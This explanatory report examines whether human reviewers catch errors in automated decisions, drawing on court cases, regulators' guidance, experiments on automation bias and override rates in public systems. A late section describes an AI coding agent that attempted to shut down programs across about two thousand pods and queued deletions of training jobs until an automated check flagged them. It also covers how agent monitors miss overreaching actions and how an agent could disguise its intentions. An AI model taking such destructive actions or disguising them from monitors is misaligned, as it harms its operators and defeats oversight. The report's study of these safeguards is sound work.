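The value of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, or if one can see that the other has already confirmed the match, the figure could stay close to 40%. An auditor should therefore check what each reviewer could see when making the decision.

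The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second check in fields where a false match might lead to an arrest.

### What Uber's reviewers had done

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether people had really reviewed Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and the company said that its Operational Risk team then decided whether to end a driver's access. The district court had accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

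Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but it did not show the appeal judges that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary from a labour research foundation). The judges had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided based on a conversation.

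One driver's case ended differently because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, and the judges found it plausible that a human had really intervened, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. They held that Uber had wrongly refused the other three drivers' requests for information about the automated decisions, so it had to disclose the factors behind those decisions and their general weighting. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to do so for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

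The same appeal court ruled that day on requests from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. They wanted information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips, according to WageIndicator. The drivers largely won both cases, and neither company could use trade secrecy to deny them their data, according to a press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2023). The Ola case is a less direct guide to what reviewers must do, because one issue was whether the decisions affected drivers significantly.

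Uber's staff in Kraków may have worked carefully, but the company could not prove it. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. To be useful in court, the record would need to show what the reviewer read, whom they contacted and why they accepted the machine's output.

The ICO has found similar weaknesses among British employers. Most of those it examined believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated ones (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*). In the ICO's case study, a system rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but in practice reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so whether an applicant gets a real review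 can vary even when the manager and software are the same.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose the benefits agency makes 6,000 decisions a week, and each reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviewing after meetings, training and breaks. Spending 25 minutes on each decision would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 83 reviewers, while spending 2 minutes would take 200 hours, or about 7 reviewers. By budgeting for only 7 reviewers, the agency would limit how thorough each review could be.

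In two minutes a reviewer can read perhaps 500 words. That is enough time to look at the score and its main factors, check the claimant's name and date of birth, and spot an obvious slip such as an extra zero. Reading a long medical report, comparing it with the legal conditions, telephoning the hospital or writing reasons for disagreeing would take longer. The late medical form is a borderline case. A quick reviewer could catch the mistake if the screen lists "form missing" as a reason for the score and shows the claimant's recent post beside it. If the post is in another system, few people working at that speed will look.

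The agency could also divide its time unevenly. If the model proposes to refuse 1,200 of the 6,000 claims, the agency might spend 25 minutes on each of those and 2 minutes on each proposed approval. This would take 660 hours, or 22 reviewers. The approvals would probably still count as solely automated, so the agency would need a legal basis for them. It would also miss many claims that it should have refused, but everyone facing a refusal would get a proper review, unlike the red applicants in the ICO's case study.

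Human review may cost more than the number of reviewers suggests. National Law Review expects relatively senior staff to do the work under California's rules, since reviewers need explicit authority to change a decision.

### Before the decision, on appeal or by sample

Draft British guidance distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which comes afterwards if someone requests it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the same draft, sets out what the later review requires. The reviewer should have the original facts as well as the system's output, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex.

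An organisation can also check a sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. To compare the three timings, suppose that 120 of the agency's 1,200 weekly refusals are wrong. Of the people refused, 150 appeal, including 30 of the 120 refused wrongly. Each appeal takes an hour because of the new evidence. Alternatively, the agency reviews a random sample of 300 refusals after sending the letters, spending 25 minutes on each. The table is based on the generous assumption that reviewers catch every error in the cases they examine.

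| | Every decision, before it takes effect | On appeal | Random sample of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 6,000 | 150 | 300 |
| Weekly hours | 2,500 | 150 | 125 |
| Reviewers | About 83 | 5 | About 4 |
| Delay | Every claimant waits for a reviewer | Appellants wait, possibly without money | None for the original decision |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 120 | 30 | About 30 |
| People who never appeal | Protected | Not protected | Protected only if the sample includes them or the agency reopens similar cases |

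Even with appeals, 90 people each week are left with a wrong refusal. Some may be too ill to appeal, and others may not understand the letter or may assume that the computer was right. If the agency counted only successful appeals, it would put the error rate among refusals at 2.5%, when the real rate is 10%.

The random sample gives a better estimate. With about 30 errors in 300 refusals, the agency could infer that the true rate was probably between 7% and 13%. Reviewers might also notice that many of the errors involved late hospital forms. The agency could then reopen every refusal involving a late hospital form, including those of people who never complained. It would have to sample approvals as well to find claims it had wrongly approved.

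Under the ICO's draft, spot checks cannot legally replace the other reviews. They are not meaningful involvement, because they miss most decisions, and they do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected does not initiate them.

### Checklists and results

Detailed standards can turn into box-ticking. The Dutch authority insists that its draft is not a checklist, but an organisation could answer its dozens of questions on a form and change nothing. Training certificates and logs of opened documents show only that someone attended the training or clicked on the files. The UK government made a more general form of this argument for its data protection reforms, which it said would let organisations focus on "important privacy outcomes - rather than ticking boxes".

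Regulators could measure what reviews achieve. EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or improving decisions. The Dutch authority's planted errors would be one way to measure this. Suppose an auditor slips 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones into the reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers overturn 20 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 40%, and 5 of the correct ones. The auditor needs both figures, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error but also reverse every correct refusal.

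Even these results can be hard to judge. If reviewers had the same rates on the agency's 1,200 proposed refusals, of which 120 are wrong, they would save 48 people from a wrongful refusal. They would also approve 108 claims that the agency should have refused, because correct refusals outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to deny a disabled person her income than to pay someone who does not qualify.

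Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and for some decisions, such as hiring, there is no agreed right answer to test against. An auditor also can't tell from the catch rate alone why reviewers miss errors. Reviewers who find only 40% of errors may lack time, never see the file or be afraid of their managers, and the auditor has to go back to the five conditions to find out which.

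## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but in most experiments they also accept many, and they change some correct results. In the hypothetical audit of the benefits agency, the reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is then

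e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the second those they introduce. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5%, or 500, wrong. Reviewers who catch 30% of these errors leave 350. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors, for a total of 540.

Review helps only if d is greater than (1 − e)f/e. In this example that is 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 38%.

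The formula assumes that reviewers properly correct every error they catch. That is reasonable if they can only approve or refuse, but an official who notices that a payment is wrong may replace it with another wrong amount. If reviewers did this with one in five of the errors they caught, they would need to catch 47.5% of the errors. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrongful refusal may be worse than a wrongful payment.

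### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias keeps d low. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of it: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

In the best-known medical experiment on errors of commission, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,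 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those numbers probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than in real screening, and no patient depended on the answers. But they do show that long experience reduces automation bias without removing it. Experts did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers saw scans on which the software had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. The share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the software to 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

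Reviewers may find it harder to catch something the machine has missed, because nothing on the screen prompts them to disagree. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the software missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The sample was small and contained unusually many software errors.

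People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it came from a human expert as when it came from a machine. This is a reason to keep the two checks on a biometric match separate.

Newer experiments use chatbots instead of image software, and chatbots can produce arguments for their answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education (2026)). According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone in the first study were right about 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71% when the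 chatbot was right and fell to roughly 31% when it was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers, so they caught at most one error in five. Across all the studies, 1,372 people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*.

A good reviewer sometimes has to admit that the file doesn't contain enough evidence for a decision and ask for more. Access to AI seems to make people less willing to do that. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) let participants decline to answer hard questions. The researchers chose a model that usually got these questions wrong, so relying on it was a poor strategy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*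 reports that without AI, participants admitted ignorance in 44% of responses and answered correctly in 27%. With AI, the figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying participants ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one raised the figures with AI only to 8% and 16%.

Most of these participants were not professionals, and they solved puzzles rather than reviewing case files. But a trial with 44 physicians also found that wrong advice from a language model worsened their diagnostic reasoning, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course did not fully protect them, though Sánchez points out that it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

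### Rejecting good advice

The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice without justification. It raises f and can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

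In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied both failings in a security task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that its testing was still under way.

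In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the civilians had an estimated 18.2% chance of following it and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for factors such as age and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was untested, while the civilians' switching rate hardly differed.

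Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' results, though they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers identifying pictures in a classroom exercise.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is less reliable. Only about half the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean that people almost never accepted it. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the 45% probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

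A large European experiment shows why it matters whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working mainly at the EU's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose among job or loan applicants. Each professional received recommendations from a system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

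These professionals rejected nearly half the advice, so they were hardly deferential. But a reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate (d = f) reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The formula fits this experiment only loosely, because a discriminatory system can still recommend a suitable applicant. Even so, the professionals' willingness to reject advice did not filter out discrimination, and their own biases also influenced their choices. The centre's account of the work, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore argues for "going beyond only 'Human' checks".

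In a University of Washington hiring experiment, by contrast, people choosing among equally qualified candidates mirrored the racial bias in the AI's suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Whether reviewers defer to the AI or resist it seems to depend on the task and setting, and human review did not remove the bias in either experiment.

### Are people and AI better together?

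Most of these experiments planted errors to see how people would react. Other studies compare the overall performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 such studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. Combining the two brought gains when people were better at the task than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

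The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically and that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. Its October 2026 release (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between studies. Many of the tasks also involved creating something with AI rather than checking its output.

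Which of the two comparisons matters depends on what an agency already uses. AI improves officials' work on average, which is the relevant result for an agency that now relies on officials alone. But an agency that already has an accurate model needs to know whether adding an official improves the model's results, and on average it does not. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

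Some combinations of people and AI also do better than the average. In a randomised trial described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but they treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not as proof that dividing the work caused the improvement.

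### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received the all-clear, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

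The researchers also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the trial, the software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The software was Transpara 1.7 (Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Its developers calibrated a pre-release version to spread examinations roughly evenly over ten scores, with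 more than 85% of cancers in the top group, as *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* explains. A clinic that sends the top-scoring tenth to two readers can therefore concentrate its scarcest staff on the group that contains most of the cancers.

This arrangement may account for much of the success. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so a low score did not by itself clear anyone. The marks also pointed to particular places that a radiologist could check by eye. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most with such narrow, easily checked outputs, and less when it offers a fluent diagnosis that takes as much work to verify as to reach independently. The Swedish researchers tested the whole arrangement at once, so nobody can say which part mattered most.

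The trial measured what AI added to radiologists' work, but it did not test AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, the ordinary practice, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were statistically consistent with no difference. The radiologist's contribution to detection was therefore modest, at least in that study.

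### Checking against the file

A Stanford trial tested a problem closer to the benefits agency's. American courts issue default judgments, many of them over debts, against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each case, and the files average 55 pages.

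The researchers used a language model to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and cites passages from the file, which the software has matched to the original documents. They chose citations because earlier research had found that evidence people can check may reduce overreliance, while free-form explanations of an AI's reasoning increase it. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They spotted 94% of the cases in which a creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, compared with 61% for unaided students, though there were only 18 such cases.

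The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a mistake that an unaided student had avoided. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference may be due to chance. They had ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff get, and with less time they might not have read the citations.

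### Loss of skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse by working with AI. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot polyps. They included only procedures done without the software, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

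The study compared two periods without assigning doctors to them at random, so it does not establish the obvious interpretation, that the doctors had come to depend on the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed somewhat between the periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

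The software generally helps while it is running. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with such software and 36.7% without. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange. The loss is more serious when the person's job is to check the machine. The agency could watch for this loss by regularly repeating the audit test in which officials decide claims without the score.

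### When the machine is rarely wrong

Review is harder to justify on accuracy alone when the system is better. The table shows the results when the same reviewers (d = 30%, f = 2%) check 10,000 decisions by systems of different quality.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review | Share of errors reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,560 | More than 8% |
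| 5% | 500 | 540 | More than 38% |
| 1% | 100 | 268 | Impossible, even if they catch all |

At a 1% error rate, there are 99 correct decisions for each wrong one, so reviewers who wrongly change even a small share of the correct decisions can add more errors than they remove. Reviewers who caught 30% of the errors would have to change fewer than about three in every 1,000 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. They might respond to a low error rate by intervening less, which would mean fewer wrong changes but probably also fewer errors caught. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

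People may also be unable to see the remaining errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people and the language model GPT-5-mini questions on subjects from science to spotting deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, fewer than a third of the model's errors. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors, but a stronger model would also have made fewer for them to catch.

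One response is to review only the doubtful cases, as the Swedish clinics did with their second readers. Suppose the system with 100 errors can pick out 500 doubtful decisions that contain 80 of them. The same reviewers would catch 24 of those errors and wrongly change about 8 correct decisions, leaving 84 errors in total. But picking the right 500 is difficult. Xu and colleagues tried to send people the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, but the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

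People may also catch more mistakes by looking for patterns across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not tell how well it worked overall. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

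## Why do people with the power to override a system seldom use it?

People in experiments often reject a machine's advice. The European personnel and banking professionals, for example, rejected nearly half of it. Officials at work seem to reject advice much less often. According to published figures for three public systems, one in Poland and two in Spain, officials overrode the system in about 5% of cases or fewer, though none of these figures is as reliable as it looks.

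### Override rates and review times

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A program calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data, including age, disability and interview answers, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. About 30% of people fell into the third profile, for which local centres had little to offer, so a wrong result could deprive someone of most of their support.

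That rate covers only formal overrides. Clerks also had to match people's spoken answers to preset options, 22 of them for one question, and a clerk who disliked a profile could have chosen a different option instead of overriding the profile. Clerks may therefore have disagreed with the system more often than the rate suggests.

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting score guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same percentage years later, though it may be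 repeating the old figure. According to a summary of the audit on the AI Incident Database, officers raised the score in the other 5% of cases, so the 95% figure doesn't show how often they thought a score was too high.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The tool affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to an audit described by Euronews (2024). About 100 staff, called validators, check its results. A Catalan justice official estimated in an interview that they agree with the tool's risk level in at least 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The estimate does not cover the later decision on parole.

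In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims when the test or treatment was not on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

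Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The documents do not show how many flagged claims the doctors approved, so nobody can calculate an override rate from them.

### What a low rate can mean

Reviewers may rarely override a system because it is usually right. Using the earlier formula's terms, the override rate is ed + (1 − e)f. This is the share of results that are errors reviewers catch, plus the share that are correct but wrongly changed. Very different systems can have the same rate, as in these two invented agencies.

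| Per 10,000 decisions | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Correct results that reviewers wrongly change | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors after review | 40 | 1,940 |

To tell the two agencies apart, an auditor has to sample the decisions that reviewers left alone and have someone decide them again without seeing the system's answer. In a sample of 200, the auditor would expect to find at most one error at agency A and about 39 at agency B. Checking the overrides would not show this difference, because 80 out of 100 are correct at each agency.

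Predictions are harder to check, because the decision can change the outcome. If police protect a woman with a high risk score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Someone kept in prison because of a high score cannot show that he would have obeyed the law outside.

Trust in the profiling system does not seem to explain why clerks at Polish job centres accepted 99% of its results. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought it should change. Job centres may have found the profiles useless without thinking them wrong.

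The evidence on RisCanvi is mixed. In official data from 2014, it rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. Because most prisoners did not reoffend, more than four in five of its medium- or high-risk ratings were false alarms. Validators who nearly always agreed with it would have endorsed many of these, but they might not have done better by disagreeing more. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient.

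### Why reviewers go along

Most research on over-reliance has looked at how people think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, instead attributes clerks' ability to oversee the system to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. A reviewer who distrusts a machine can still approve its results for several practical reasons.

The most obvious reason is caseload. In 2014, when profiling began, each career counsellor in a Polish labour office had 863 clients on average, according to the OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*. A counsellor who worked 1,700 hours a year would have had just under two hours a year for all work on each client. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason Polish clerks rarely overrode the program. In Spain, Eticas found that officers raised VioGén's scores even less often when they felt overworked.

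Many organisations also ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the model. If an official has six minutes for each benefit claim and needs fifteen to justify an override, each override uses up the time for two and a half other claims. She will probably accept the model's decision unless she is sure it is wrong. Written reasons are still useful because they deter careless overrides and help auditors. The agency could keep them and reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random share of acceptances.

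Fear of blame also discourages overrides. Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk who moved a man into a better-funded profile would have had to answer for it if the man stayed unemployed, while a clerk who wrongly left him in the third profile could say that the computer had put him there. A mistaken override is also easier to find, since it is on record. Whether either clerk would be at fault in law is a separate question.

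Some reviewers lack the information they need to disagree with the system. Former Cigna employees said that the doctors did not see patient records, and that claims sent for automatic denial lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender. A doctor could then judge whether the list was sensible in general, but not whether a particular patient needed the test.

A person on the loop may also have too little time to stop an action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an AI agent at the AI company Anthropic that tried to shut down programs across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. The agent also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. If they had started, someone watching would have had to notice them, understand them and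 halt them before they did damage. A delay or advance approval would give people time, but advance approval can produce more requests than anyone will read.

### AI agents that ask for permission

Many AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, ask the user to approve each risky step. The user is in the loop and can refuse. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of approval requests according to an early figure in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement.

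A low refusal rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

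The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same at the start. The decline fits the idea that people stop reading requests that nearly always turn out to be safe.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. A plan appears once and describes the work in terms the user understands, while a single command may be technical and one of dozens. Some of those rejections are surely changes of mind rather than caught errors, but people who approve almost every command are evidently willing to refuse when they can judge what they are asked to approve.

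Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch off this protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among users of OpenAI's own programming agent, Codex. Some OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

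Both companies responded by moving most approvals from the user to software. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a second agent that reviews any action that exceeds the first agent's limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the limits. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The first agent found a safer method for 4 of the refused actions, so 3 requests reached the user instead of 720. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on several paid Claude Code plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

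The automated checks make mistakes too. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

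### Green's argument against oversight rules

If people seldom override a system, a law that requires human oversight may do harm by making the system look safer than it is. Ben Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. Drawing on research on human judgement, he argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. Officials and the public get a false sense of security, while agencies and suppliers can avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who had the final say.

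The argument also applies to Cigna, a private company. Insurance rules in many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor's signature made the denial look like a medical judgement, but the former employees said nobody had made one.

Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and democratically approve or reject it. Before relying on officials to check refusals, for example, the benefits agency would have to test them on realistic claims, with the time and information they would have at work, and publish how many errors they caught.

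Poland's experience gives this approach some support. Outside institutions, rather than the clerks, stopped the profiling system. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, campaigners obtained its scoring rules, and the human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. The court ruled against it in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool used, and the government decided to abolish it. But this took more than four years, while Green's procedure would have come before anyone was profiled.

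His test could also be too strict. Few agencies have shown that their officials decide well without an algorithm, so requiring proof only for the new arrangement could keep a worse one in place. A fairer test would compare the two on the same cases. Small agencies might lack the staff to run a convincing trial, but those using the same system for the same kind of decision could share results.

### The case for keeping review

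Green's argument is strongest against reviewers who approve each result in passing. Appeals are different, because the person affected can supply facts and has a reason to press the case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to pay for, appealed twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor then read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified.

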